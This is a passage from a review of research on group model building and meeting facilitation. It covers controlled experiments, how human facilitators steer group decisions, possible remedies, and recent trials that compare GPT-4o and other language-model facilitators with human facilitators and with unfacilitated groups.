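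Only 14 of the 81 cases measured results with numbers. Twelve of these used a questionnaire after the project that asked people to judge their own progress. The other two measured insight and agreement more objectively, by testing people before and after.

Both of those studies found a significant increase in insight, so the many favourable reports on learning are probably not just politeness. The results for agreement were weaker. In the study on health insurance, people's views of the problem did not become significantly more alike. In the other, which had a comparison group, people came closer on the system's goals but not significantly closer on strategies for changing it. Two studies can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a group may learn something about a problem and still disagree about what to do.

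The review similarly notes that "consensus" meant agreement on the causes of a problem in some reports and agreement on a course of action in others. Everyone in the hospital could accept that shorter waits bring more referrals, but one manager could take this as a reason to hire staff and another as proof that hiring is pointless.

About half of the 64 projects on real problems led to changes in an organisation or system, and in 19 the changes reportedly had good results. The true share could be higher, because some reports were written immediately after the project and would miss later changes. It could also be lower for group model building as a whole, because consultants are less likely to write about projects where their advice had no effect. Akkermans and Vennix doubted that anyone could prove such effects on a business, because too many other things affect its performance. For their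 later projects, too little time had also passed to observe any change.

In *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016) counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, including controlled experiments, field experiments and before-and-after tests. They found evidence for a range of outcomes, particularly for what participants learned and how they behaved, but little to help anyone choose between group model building tools or know when a particular one is appropriate.

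Scott and colleagues consider the evidence good enough to justify using the method to improve communication and agreement. They also ask researchers to study several cases at once, work more in real organisations, and add objective measures to their surveys. The earlier reviewers had found much the same weakness in measurement, so the growing number of studies had not fixed it.

### Whether the changes last

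A change in understanding matters little if it fades before anyone has to make a decision. In *Mechanisms for Understanding Mental Model Change in Group Model Building*, Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2014) studied people who had attended workshops where delayed evaluations suggested a lasting change in how they thought about the problem. Because the study started from workshops where the change seemed to have lasted, it can help to explain how lasting change happens but not how often. In *Explaining how group model building supports enduring agreement*, Scott (2017) also argues that group model building can help groups reach lasting agreements.

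The companion modelling evaluations show how hard a late follow-up can be. Waiting three years on Tarawa gave landowners time to change how they looked after their wells, but also to forget the workshop. Evaluators who record what each person thinks before the first session don't have to rely on people remembering their earlier views, but most of the ADD-ComMod evaluations began too late for this.

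Evaluators also still lacked a common list of things to measure. In *Presenting a comprehensive multi-scale evaluation framework for participatory modelling programs*, Lee, Hickie and colleagues (2022) found 11 studies that described a way of evaluating participatory modelling. The studies differed in their purposes, their terms and when they took measurements. Lee and colleagues combined them into 30 criteria, which cover whether a project was feasible, what people valued in it, what changed, and whether it could continue. They separate effects on individuals, the group and the wider system, so a project can't use participants' satisfaction as proof of a wider effect, such as a cleaner river.

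Researchers still have to combine small studies, and a shared framework would make that easier. *Evaluating Stakeholder Consensus* (2024), a thesis on how groups reach agreement through group model building and other participatory modelling, draws on 17 studies covering 26 cases. If each study defines agreement differently, adding more studies won't show whether participants agreed about the problem, about the solution, or only that the workshop had gone well.

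## Group model building compared with ordinary meetings

Most field projects had no comparison group, so their good results may have come from the meeting itself rather than the model. A few researchers have compared groups that built models with groups that held ordinary meetings, and their results are less encouraging than the field reports.

### The Radboud experiment

The best-controlled comparison took place at Radboud University in Nijmegen. McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2009), in *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, studied 130 business students in groups of five. Thirteen groups used group model building with a facilitator. The other 13 met without support, with one student acting as chairperson.

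Every group played the managers of the *Saturday Evening Post*, a former American magazine with falling profits, and had an hour to decide what to do. This was a hidden profile task, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Each student received one department's information, such as circulation's or production's, and instructions to promote that department's interests while working out what was best for the magazine.

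Feedback loops often create this kind of problem. The hospital's booking clerk, for example, knew about the referrals, but perhaps only a manager knew how quickly extra staff would shorten the wait, so neither could see the whole loop alone. McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and Vennix had tested this idea in a pilot experiment (*Effectiveness of Group Model Building in discovering hidden profiles in strategic decision-making*, 2008). Because of the pilot, they kept the next problem fairly simple and chose the magazine, which had only one main loop.

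The modelling groups listed variables, linked them in a diagram on a whiteboard and discussed any loop that appeared. The unsupported groups had pens and paper but no whiteboard. Afterwards the researchers entered each group's decisions into an existing simulation of the magazine. The simulation raised or lowered each chosen policy by 20 per cent.

The average financial result was −527 for the unsupported groups and −523 for the modelling groups, which is practically the same. Members of the modelling groups were also no more satisfied with their meetings. The researchers had made seven predictions in favour of group model building, and the data supported none of them.

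The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because it had only 13 groups on each side and their results varied widely. The figures are compatible with a true difference of up to about 160 points, or 30 per cent of the average result, in either direction.

McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues conclude that there were "no winners", but members of the unsupported groups gave higher ratings on one measure, which covered participation, common understanding and team spirit. The researchers had predicted the opposite and used a one-sided test, which cannot detect a difference in the other direction. The difference would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. Even that test would overstate the evidence, because it treats all 130 students as independent when each had spent an hour in a group with four others. Still, the ratings provide no evidence that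 modelling made people feel better heard.

The facilitator's experience affected the ratings. The researchers rescaled some of the measures, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | No facilitator | Facilitator with little experience | Facilitator with medium experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoning | 3.80 | 3.46 | 3.94 |
| Participation and common understanding | 20.5 | 15.8 | 19.5 |
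| Overall satisfaction | 20.9 | 18.4 | 22.1 |
| Simulated financial result | −527 | −518 | −527 |

Students gave the more experienced facilitators significantly higher ratings on the first three measures, but their groups' decisions were no better. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it involves only two facilitators with medium experience and three with little. The students may simply have liked the two more experienced facilitators more.

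In *Asking Questions*, McCardle-Keurentjes and Rouwette (2018) later studied recordings of the same 26 groups. Questions made up 34 per cent of what the facilitators said and 13 per cent of what the chairpersons said. A typical facilitator asked 125 questions, about five times as many as a typical chairperson. Each chairperson also had to defend the interests of a department.

Most of the facilitators' questions drew out information or checked that people understood and agreed with each other, for example by asking whether everyone thought that one thing led to another. Questions that challenged people's reasoning became more common later in the session. McCardle-Keurentjes and Rouwette write that such questions made up a larger share of the total in the modelling groups, but by their own figures the share was smaller, typically 22 per cent of facilitators' questions compared with 32 per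 cent of chairpersons'. Facilitators asked more of them only because they asked more questions of every kind.

McCardle-Keurentjes and Rouwette did not analyse whether groups that heard more questions made better decisions. But the two papers together show that meetings with five times as many questions, which typically lasted ten minutes longer, did not produce better decisions on average.

The strongest objection to the experiment is that an hour is too short. McCardle-Keurentjes and Rouwette say that such a diagram generally takes three meetings of about three hours each, although some projects use a single four-hour workshop. The students also had to learn the method during that hour. They may have had hardly any time left to choose a policy after finishing the diagram, while the unsupported groups could discuss policies from the start.

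### Two teams in Las Vegas

*Group Model Building Wins* (Dwyer and Stave, 2008) compared two teams that local governments set up in Las Vegas in March 2004 to advise on urban growth. One was a task force of 17 citizens from seven interest areas, who met 21 times over 13 months with two professional facilitators. The other was a group of 12 to 15 staff from 11 local government bodies, who used group model building and met 42 times over 18 months.

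Dwyer and Stave sorted about 2,800 comments from the meetings by topic. More than 40 per cent of the task force's discussion was about solutions and less than 5 per cent was about what caused the problem. The members began proposing solutions almost immediately. One later said, "We kept mixing the problem and potential solutions in the same pot". The modelling team defined the problem, then discussed its causes, and then turned to solutions.

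This is good evidence that the discussions differed, but the method itself produces some of the difference, because a facilitator who keeps asking what causes what will hear more about causes.

Dwyer and Stave also rated the modelling team higher on communication, handling conflict, reaching consensus, commitment and completing its mission. They conclude that system dynamics is a better basis for sound decisions. But they don't compare what the two teams recommended, so the modelling team may have agreed more fully on worse advice.

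Comparing only two teams also can't prove that the method made the difference. Government staff may find it easier to agree than citizens chosen to represent competing interests, and the modelling team met twice as often. Dwyer and Stave both facilitated and assessed the modelling team. They attended nearly all its meetings but observed only about half of the task force's, mostly on video. Their scoring protocol was meant to give the same result whoever used it, but they do not report asking anyone else to try it.

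### Split management teams and a project in a hurry

Herrera, McCardle-Keurentjes and Videira (2016), in *Evaluating Facilitated Modelling Processes and Outcomes*, found a better way to compare methods on real problems. They split the management team of each of two organisations in half and gave both halves the same problem. Herrera facilitated all four groups.

In each organisation, one half used group model building in both its workshops. The other half began with strategic options development and analysis, in which people map how possible actions would serve their goals, and switched to group model building for the second workshop. Group model building starts by asking how a problem developed, while the other method starts with what people think about current and future issues.

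The combined approach drew out a wider range of ideas and changed people's thinking more, but group model building alone produced more discussion of causes and left people more committed to the final solution. Hearing more views may make it harder to back a single plan. Switching methods could also have weakened commitment, since people may feel less ownership of a model when the diagrams change halfway through.

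With only four groups, these differences could reflect who was in each half. The experiment also can't show that either method is better than an ordinary meeting, because none of the groups held one.

*Group Model Building in a Pressure Cooker* (Gerrits and Vaandrager, 2017) examines whether a shortened procedure would work. In 2013, officials in Rotterdam wanted to know how far the city could cut spending on waste and cleaning before the cuts set off a downward spiral. Elections were six months away, and there was time for only two of the four planned workshops.

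The researchers took two shortcuts. They let the officials collect the material for the first draft of the model, which experts usually do, and they accepted a group of 17 people who all worked on strategy for the city. To make up for the group's similar backgrounds, they told the officials to interview a wide range of people.

Most of the officials chose close colleagues to interview. Few tried to build a model, and those who did usually got it wrong. One official saw no need to ask outsiders, such as street cleaners or residents, because he or she thought the organisation already had all the knowledge it needed. Having a language model draw the diagram would not have helped, because the officials had talked to the wrong people.

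The researchers held the second workshop anyway and then presented a revised model at a third session. Some officials couldn't follow its many loops, and others thought it too general to reveal anything new. The strategists then said they had really wanted a control panel for budget cuts, and the project ended.

Gerrits and Vaandrager advise against both shortcuts, but they had no group that followed the full procedure. The department was deeply divided about the project from the start, and time pressure and internal rivalry could have ruined the full procedure too. Their paper is valuable mainly because it describes a failure, which, as they note, researchers seldom do.

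### Why field reports are more favourable

Part of the gap arises because field and laboratory researchers measure different things. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies published between 2010 and 2024. The eight that measured how well people made decisions were all laboratory experiments, and participants built a model themselves in only one. Researchers who studied people building models usually measured understanding or agreement. A group can agree more without deciding better, so a good field result and a poor laboratory result don't necessarily conflict.

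This can't be the whole explanation, because the Radboud students also rated their meetings, much as field participants do, and modelling sessions scored no higher than ordinary ones. Self-report alone is also unlikely to explain the gap, because if people tended to overrate modelling in questionnaires, the students should have done so too.

The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. The Radboud students were as satisfied with an ordinary meeting as with a modelling session, which a study of only the modelling groups could not have shown. McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues cite an old worry that a group may benefit simply because someone does something special with it and its problem. Researchers still often rely on participants' opinions. *An analysis of participants' introductory experience with causal loop diagrams* (Connolly and Doole, 2024), for instance, used a survey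 and interviews to test whether low-budget workshops on water management in New Zealand built shared understanding.

The client's willingness probably matters too. An organisation that pays for workshops and frees its staff to attend usually wants them to succeed, whereas the students came as part of a course. In Rotterdam, where many officials doubted the project, the result was bad even though the problem was real. The method may work well for groups that want it. If so, field reports are accurate about those groups but are a poor guide to how the method would work for others.

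The students also had no stake in their department's position, so the facilitator had little real conflict to help them through. Their task had a known answer, which the simulation could score. A real group may mainly need a plan that people with opposing interests will carry out, and a simulation of profits doesn't measure that. Both explanations are plausible, but no study has tested either by changing only the stakes or only the type of task.

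The amount of time groups spent modelling fits the results better. Modelling showed no benefit in one hour at Radboud and failed after a few rushed sessions in Rotterdam, but the Las Vegas team did well over 42 meetings. However, these are only three very different projects, and keen groups tend to give a method more time, so enthusiasm may explain part of the pattern.

Colin Eden objected that controlled experiments remove key features of the real situation, and this objection applies to the Radboud task. Rouwette and colleagues report that he called such research "positively misleading rather than just inappropriate" because it depends on repeatable situations. Finlay answered that in field cases nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the facilitator, the situation or the software.

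Eden is right that an hour with students can't show what a longer process does for managers who have to live with the result. That is a reason to discount the experiment, but it doesn't make the field reports any stronger. Researchers can study a real problem and still make a fair comparison, as Herrera and colleagues did. Another team could repeat their design but give half of the managers an ordinary meeting.

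The data best support two explanations. One is that field researchers credit the model with benefits that an ordinary meeting would also have brought, and the students' ratings are direct evidence for this. The other is that the Radboud groups had too little time to benefit from modelling. This is more of a guess, since nobody has run the same experiment with longer sessions.

### Whether the diagram does the work

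Many practitioners think that group model building works because everyone can see the diagram, point to it and change it. If a booking clerk says in an ordinary meeting that waiting time affects referrals, people may forget the remark as soon as someone else speaks. In group model building, the remark becomes an arrow on a whiteboard from waiting time to referrals. A doctor who disagrees can object to the arrow instead of to the clerk, and the group can erase it or add a missing step.

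McCardle-Keurentjes and Rouwette explain that the facilitator adds only what all the participants accept, so the diagram also records what they have agreed so far. As in AtollGame, a disputed point may be left out. De Gooyert (2023) warns that people who avoid sensitive issues can leave a modelling workshop with their differences still hidden. Their diagram could make them look more united than they are.

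Most of the evidence for this mechanism comes from participants' own accounts. Members of the Las Vegas modelling team called the model a good vehicle for discussion and said they reached consensus because they had helped to build it. One thought the model would have prevented anyone from steering the group. Scott and colleagues also looked for mechanisms in participants' accounts of their workshops. Such accounts are a good source of ideas about how a diagram helps, but participants can't know how the same discussion would have gone without one.

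In *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018) tested the diagram separately, again using the *Saturday Evening Post*. A conference abstract for the experiment, *Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, reports that 93 students each worked alone and imagined they belonged to a group. Some drew their own diagram and others received a finished one, with either their own department's information or everyone's. A control group received only notes of a meeting.

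The diagram made no difference to how much importance students gave the crucial facts, how well they understood the problem's structure or how confident they were in their decisions. But among students who drew their own diagram, those who gave the crucial facts more weight also tended to understand the structure better and feel more confident. This link between confidence and understanding could be useful in a meeting, where people often follow whoever sounds most confident. But it could also mean only that the more able students did better at everything.

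The experiment is evidence against the idea that a diagram helps a person working alone to see a feedback loop. It did not test the shared part of the mechanism, in which people point at arrows and dispute them, because each participant worked alone. The result is discouraging for using a language model to send each member of a group a finished diagram to read alone, since that situation resembles the experiment.

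The Radboud groups shared a diagram but decided no better than the others. They also had a facilitator, an unfamiliar procedure and only an hour, and these differences could have hidden any benefit from the diagram. A direct test would give every group the same facilitator, questions and time, but let only half the groups see and change a diagram. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the facilitator contributes as much to successful projects as the diagram does.

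## How human facilitators sway a group

Griffith, Fuller and Northcraft (1998), in *Facilitator Influence in Group Support Systems*, describe a paradox in facilitation. A facilitator's job is to improve how a group makes decisions without making them for it, but the job requires influence, which can also change what the group decides. The paper is about group support systems, which are programs that help people in a meeting share ideas and vote, but the problem arises whenever someone runs a meeting.

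Steering is a shift in a group's decision that comes from the facilitator and not from the participants' own reasons. Suppose the facilitator at the hospital stops a talkative manager so that the booking clerk can speak. The clerk explains about the referrals, and the group gives up its plan to hire staff. The facilitator has changed the result but has not steered the group, because the group changed its mind on the basis of what the clerk knew. It would have been steering if the group had dropped the plan because the facilitator frowned whenever anyone defended it.

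Facilitators influence the process when they decide who speaks, in what order and for how long. They influence the content when they add facts, ideas or opinions about the problem. They may do either on purpose. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) gives an extreme example from Porto Alegre in Brazil, where residents help decide how to spend public money. One of the researchers attended the weekly council meetings and saw moderators interrupt, shout, arrange the agenda strategically and even threaten participants.

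Facilitators can also sway people without meaning to. *Facilitating Democracy* (Dahl and Svanæs, 2020) describes a project in which Lindsay and colleagues were designing devices to help people with dementia walk safely. Some participants were reluctant to criticise the designs, and the team suspected they didn't want to offend designers they had come to like. They became much more critical once their regular contact stressed that the devices were only prototypes and played down the work behind them. Until then, the team's friendliness had probably made its designs seem more popular than they were.

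### The means of influence

In *Negotiating Authority in Facilitation Practice*, Westin and Montgomerie (2024) analysed recordings of 15 online meetings in Sweden, some about wolves and other large carnivores and some about forestry. They identified three "power moves". Sequencing sets the order of speakers and topics, framing sets what the discussion is about, and concluding sets how and when the discussion ends.

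At one meeting, participants started debating when to count wolves, which wasn't on the agenda. After a few minutes the facilitator told them to drop the question and phone each other later. One replied that they would put their views in a letter, and the facilitator agreed. The agency running the process would still get the argument, but the other participants might never hear it.

At another meeting on carnivores, the facilitator showed a diagram of types of conflict and proposed discussing predators as a source of social conflict. Participants had not discussed the agenda beforehand, but they kept to this topic for the whole hour. Anyone who thought the real problem was something else would have had to challenge the topic first.

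The same facilitator then chose as first speaker someone who had read the article the diagram came from, and so already knew her way of looking at the problem. Calling on people can also widen a discussion. In Mae Salaep, the Christian leader proposed the shared weirs only after the facilitator asked for other suggestions. Without that question, the group might have settled on the council representative's reservoir.

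Rewording is harder to notice. Suppose the hospital's clerk says that family doctors refer more patients when they hear the wait is short, and the facilitator replies, "So doctors are sending people who don't need an operation." The clerk didn't say that, but the facilitator has now blamed the doctors and made stricter referral rules look like the obvious answer. The clerk may not want to correct the facilitator in front of the managers.

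The facilitator who draws the diagram also decides what goes into it. A nurse might mention cancelled operations while the facilitator is drawing the referral loop. If the facilitator promises to return to the point and forgets, the group may later look for solutions in a diagram that doesn't include cancellations. Such influence can also be deliberate. Tavella and Franco (2014), in *Dynamics of group knowledge production in facilitated modelling workshops*, cite a warning from Ackermann and Eden that people can use a model to impose a particular view or to distract a group from the real issues.

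Finally, the facilitator can declare that the group has agreed or that the discussion is over. One Swedish facilitator asked participants how they wanted to organise future meetings. After hearing a few views, he said the organisers would consider them when planning. He gave no reason for taking the decision away from the group, and nobody asked for one. Declaring agreement is riskier when only three of twelve people have spoken, because the other nine may be silent for the same reasons as the poorer farmers in Mae Salaep.

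Facilitators can make any of these moves more or less openly. Westin and Montgomerie place each move on a scale from authority, where people go along without asking for reasons, to argumentation, where everyone can discuss what to do. The table shows how the hospital's facilitator might move the group on from cancelled operations.

| Position | What the facilitator might say |
|---|---|
| Authority | "Now let's look at staffing." |
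| Tempered authority | "I think we should leave cancellations there and look at staffing." |
| Tempered argumentation | "Let's look at staffing now. Does anyone think we should stay on cancellations?" |
| Argumentation | "We could stay on cancellations or move on to staffing. What are the reasons for each?" |

The first version is the quickest and is usually fine when nobody minds. It is also the easiest to miss, because nothing in it shows that the group could have done something else.

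Participants can refuse to follow a facilitator's lead. In one of the carnivore meetings, the facilitator presented a new way of measuring a predator population, which could affect the balance of power between conservation and hunting organisations. A participant objected to seeing unfamiliar numbers. The facilitator explained the method and invited further comments. She then tried twice to end the discussion, but people kept arguing, and she eventually said she had another meeting and left.

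Westin and Montgomerie did not examine whether these moves affected the policies that came out of the meetings. They studied only what people said aloud, so they would also have missed nods and frowns. Their study shows how facilitators try to influence a discussion, but testing whether the group then decides differently requires an experiment.

### What the experiments measured

Most experiments on facilitators have measured how well the meeting went. Anson, Bostrom and Wynne (1995), in *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes*, gave 48 groups a facilitator, meeting software, both or neither. Each group designed a production strategy and then carried it out. Groups with a facilitator worked together better and felt more united, while software alone had no such benefit. The facilitator and the software tended to strengthen each other's effects.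 The strategies' performance did not differ significantly between conditions.

This result doesn't contradict the paradox. A facilitator could lead a group to choose a different strategy that performs equally well, and a measure of performance would not detect the change. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on performance, since an even split would put only 24 groups on each side of the comparison. The facilitator's quality also made a difference, which may help explain why results vary. Miller notes in *Facilitator Effects On The Process Of GSS Appropriation* that researchers have not consistently found benefits from adding a facilitator to meeting software.

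Shields (2002), in *The Role of Group Dynamics in Mental Model Development*, tested facilitation on 58 airline employees in 14 small groups. Each group had 50 minutes to plan a change in a fictitious organisation by adjusting six levers. Some groups used a simulator and others used a written case. Some groups also had a facilitator who followed a script and asked questions such as what would happen if the group carried out its plan.

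The facilitator made no significant difference to how much people agreed with their group's strategy or felt that it reflected their input. The simulator increased their sense of input, which averaged 4.16 out of 5 with the simulator and 3.48 with the written case. In the simulator groups, facilitation was associated with worse understanding on one rating task and better understanding on another.

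All these measure the process or learning. Each group also wrote down its strategy, including how it would set the levers. Comparing these strategies could have shown whether facilitated groups made different choices, but Shields analysed people's comments and ratings instead.

The analysis of questions in the Radboud experiment also covered only the process. A facilitator who asks "What about raising the price?" introduces an idea without openly supporting it. The researchers counted such questions as prompts for reflection, but did not test whether groups adopted the ideas in them. Counting questions also gives each one equal weight, though a single suggestion might influence the decision more than a hundred requests for clarification.

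Spada and Vreeland did measure a shift in the decision. In 2007, 107 students in a politics course at Yale University discussed their coursework in 24 small groups and then voted by secret ballot. The result bound the whole class, and the students did not know they were in an experiment.

A graduate student moderated each group. Some moderators read out three short statements in favour of one option, and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. Others read three neutral statements. Students first voted on whether to write three short papers or one short paper and one long one. With neutral moderators, 17 per cent chose the option with the long paper. Moderators who supported that option raised its share by about 20 percentage points.

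Moderators who supported the three short papers seemed to raise that option's share of the vote by 14 points, but the evidence for this is weaker because few students were left to persuade. In the second vote, on exams, 94 per cent of students with neutral moderators chose a midterm as well as a final exam. Support for this option fell by about 20 points when moderators argued for a single final exam.

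These are large effects for three scripted statements and nodding, especially as the moderators complained that the script left them feeling paralysed. But the effects are less certain than the statistics suggest, because Spada and Vreeland treated the students as independent, although members of a group heard the same moderator and one another. In the simplest analysis of the first vote, a correlation of about 0.2 between groupmates' votes would be enough to make the 20-point effect insignificant at the 5 per cent level. The effect looks more secure when the analysis accounts for what students wanted beforehand, and a similar effect appeared in the second vote.

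It is also unclear how much of this was steering. The statements combined an endorsement with an argument, so some students may have found the argument convincing, while others may have followed the moderator because he or she seemed to be in charge. Spada and Vreeland cite a laboratory experiment by Park in which moderators who seemed more expert had more influence.

A rule about taking turns may have mattered almost as much as a moderator's opinion. In some groups, students could speak for only one minute at a time, and nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance. In the first vote, this rule moved about 17 per cent of votes towards the less popular option, whatever the moderator said. It had no significant effect in the second vote, where hardly anyone had held the minority view before the discussion. If the first result is right, a facilitator can change a decision without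 expressing an opinion.

Evidence from outside the classroom is mixed. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a national discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, where the organisers randomly assigned discussion leaders to groups. According to Spada and Vreeland's summary, the leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' answers, and opinions moved towards the leaders' own. But the researchers recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the discussions, so the groups might have influenced the leaders. Only some leaders ran more than one group, which also makes it harder to separate a leader's effect from that of the participants.

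By contrast, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no sign that facilitators had an effect when a national sample of Tanzanian voters discussed how to use the country's natural gas revenue. An experiment by Farrar and colleagues, which Spada and Vreeland also review, found no robust difference between active and passive moderators, none of whom expressed a view.

One explanation is that facilitators have a large effect mainly when they reveal what they want. The leaders in São Tomé were public officials and prominent members of civil society, who may have found it hard to hide their opinions. This explanation fits most of the results, but not the effect of the turn-taking rule, and the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

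### Whether neutrality is the right ideal

Facilitators often describe themselves as neutral. Westin and Montgomerie argue that this description hides facilitators' influence and misleads people training for the job. Participants who believe it also have less reason to check what the facilitator is doing.

A stronger argument is that there may be no neutral way to run a meeting. Free discussion favours people who are quick to speak, while strict turns may help those with an unpopular view. Organisers have to choose one or the other. At Yale the choice seems to have changed votes, and neither result can be treated as what the group "really" wanted.

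Facilitators also need some authority to do things that participants value, such as stopping one person from talking over everyone else. Westin and Montgomerie draw on the political theorist Mark Warren, who argues that authority can be democratic if people can question it and its holder can then give reasons they accept. By this standard, the facilitator who postponed the debate about wolves did nothing wrong as long as she could have explained why if asked.

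But facilitators shouldn't give up on neutrality altogether. They can't avoid influencing a group, but they can avoid backing an option, and the Yale experiment suggests that this restraint matters. A facilitator who has learned that complete neutrality is impossible might also feel free to push for a favourite result. Facilitators should therefore keep their opinions on the decision to themselves, admit that running the meeting gives them power, and be ready to justify how they use it. Whether a convener should ever side openly with weaker participants is a separate question.

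### Remedies

Griffith and colleagues suggest that facilitators should acknowledge their influence and that training and professional standards could help limit it. Organisers can also change how they set up the meeting. None of the experiments above tested the remedies below, so the case for each depends mostly on which means of influence it affects.

| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | Main weakness |
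|---|---|---|
| The facilitator declares any interests | Deliberate steering by someone with a stake in the result | Doesn't reveal influence the facilitator is unaware of |
| Different people facilitate and build the model | One person controlling both the discussion and the diagram | Costs more, and colleagues may share the same assumptions |
| The facilitator knows little about the subject | Opinions disguised as questions or summaries | The facilitator may miss or garble a technical point |
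| Someone keeps a full record | Points that disappear or change meaning | People may read it only after the decision |
| Participants can overrule the facilitator | Unwanted agendas and premature claims of agreement | Confident people will use this power most |

A facilitator who discloses an interest, such as being paid by the agency that wants the plan, tells participants what to watch for, but one who discloses an opinion may simply win votes for it. This happened at Yale, where the moderators were completely open about which option they supported. In Sweden, three of the four facilitators worked for the agencies that had started the discussions. An outside consultant may look more impartial, but participants may know less about who the consultant's clients are.

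The Albany team assigned facilitating and modelling to different people early on, but companion modellers rarely did. A separate facilitator can ask on the group's behalf why the modeller left something out, but this works only if the facilitator is willing to embarrass a colleague in public.

A facilitator who knows nothing about hospitals can't easily push a favourite way to shorten the waiting list, but can still cut a clerk short by accident. Facilitators also learn about a problem as they run meetings on it. Some facilitators in the Radboud experiment ran several groups on the same problem. The researchers asked them to start afresh each time but recognised that this might be difficult. An organiser who wants an uninformed facilitator for each of ten meetings on the same problem may therefore need several people.

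Records help facilitators notice habits they were unaware of. Dahl and Svanæs went back through transcripts and notes from their own health care projects, looking for moments when they might have reduced the influence of the weaker group. They distinguish between giving people a voice, such as letting a patient talk for ten minutes in a workshop, and letting them have a say, which means that their contributions can affect the result.

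They chose and graded the moments themselves, so they could have overlooked the same things both times. Letting a participant or an outsider pick them would be better. The group could also check the notes during a break, while there is still time to restore a missing point.

Of the remedies in the table, only the power to overrule lets participants correct the facilitator on the spot. The Swedish participants who kept arguing about predator numbers stopped the facilitator from closing the discussion on her terms, but the meeting ended without a procedure for deciding what should happen next. A simple rule would have helped, such as letting any two people put a topic back on the agenda. People who depend on someone else in the room should be able to make that request anonymously, or the rule will mostly serve those already confident enough to object.

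Some researchers would go further and let the participants run the process. In *Demystifying facilitation*, Yearworth and White (2017) studied an online modelling workshop in which the facilitator was no more visible than anyone else. They suggest that such methods could eventually lead to participant-led sessions. This would remove the outsider's influence, but somebody would still have to choose the next topic. In the Radboud groups without a facilitator, the student who did this also had to defend a department's interests.

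Organisers who run several groups on the same question can also check directly for steering. They can assign facilitators at random, have each one run several groups, and compare what the groups decide. If one facilitator's groups keep reaching a conclusion that other groups don't, the organisers should read those groups' transcripts first.

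## What language-model facilitators do to a group

An AI facilitator is easier to test than a human one, because the same program can follow the same instructions with hundreds of groups. Since 2025, several research teams have randomly assigned groups to meet with or without an AI facilitator. The models they used are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The oldest, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and several others were small models chosen partly for their speed.

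### Choosing a city

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) put 1,475 people into 281 groups. Each group had ten minutes of online chat to choose which of three invented cities should host a sporting event like the Olympics. Like the magazine exercise at Radboud, this was a hidden profile task.

Each of the three cities had ten facts, and each of the five members received 14 or 15 of the 30. The researchers scored a favourable fact as 1, an unfavourable one as −1 and a neutral one as 0. The table shows the total scores for the full set of facts and for the facts each member received. Members are listed by the colours that identified them in the chat.

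| Facts available | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue's facts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Orange's facts | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Green's, Pink's or Red's facts | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Eldoron is clearly the best city, but all five members start with information that favours Myloria. Everyone knows that Eldoron is humid and that its residents are friendly, and these two facts cancel out. Eldoron has six other points in its favour, but only one person knows each of five of them, and two people know the other. Most people know Myloria's good points, and few know its drawbacks. If the group voted immediately, it would probably choose Myloria unanimously.

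Some groups had no facilitator. Others saw a reminder on the screen that people might have different information. In a third set, the facilitator was a sixth participant, a paid volunteer like the others rather than a professional. In the rest, GPT-4o was the facilitator and wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o could see the facts, and both had the same instructions, which were to make sure that everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons.

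Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned on average 2.9 more facts than groups without a facilitator, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The extra facts came partly from the quietest members. GPT-4o addressed somebody by name in 68 per cent of its messages, for instance to point out that a participant called Red hadn't spoken yet. The human volunteers did so in only 25 per cent of theirs, perhaps because they found it awkward to single out a stranger.

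| Percentage of groups | No facilitator | Reminder | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a fact | 39 | 44 | 47 | 61 |
| Most members chose Eldoron | 31 | 21 | 30 | 23 |
| Eldoron led on the facts mentioned | 60 | 48 | 47 | 63 |

In the second row, groups with GPT-4o chose the best city slightly less often than groups without help, although the difference is not significant. With only 70 groups in each condition, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 23 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The experiment therefore can't show that GPT-4o made decisions worse, but a large improvement is unlikely.

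The last row shows how often groups would have been right if they had chosen by adding up the facts their members mentioned. Groups with GPT-4o would have been right 63 per cent of the time, and groups without a facilitator 60 per cent. So the extra facts hardly changed how many groups had enough information to choose well. In both conditions, many groups mentioned enough facts to identify the right answer but chose another.

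Alsobay and colleagues found that a point in Myloria's score affected the choice between the two cities almost twice as much as a point in Eldoron's. Participants liked Myloria at the start and may have paid more attention to facts about it. Listing more facts may also have left them less time to weigh each one, especially as GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators. Participants rated GPT-4o better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting.

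Some of these groups may not have made a mistake, since participants had to judge for themselves how much each fact mattered. The scores weight every fact equally, but a group could reasonably care more about volunteers than about pleasant breezes. However, the researchers had asked other people to rate the facts beforehand and found none that most people thought decisive, so Eldoron's four-point lead is hard to dismiss entirely.

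As at Radboud, more active facilitation did not lead to better decisions; a facilitator can get people to speak without getting the group to change its mind.

### A newer trial with a better result

The best evidence that an AI facilitator can improve a decision comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Unaided groups succeeded 32.6 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for groups with GPT-5.

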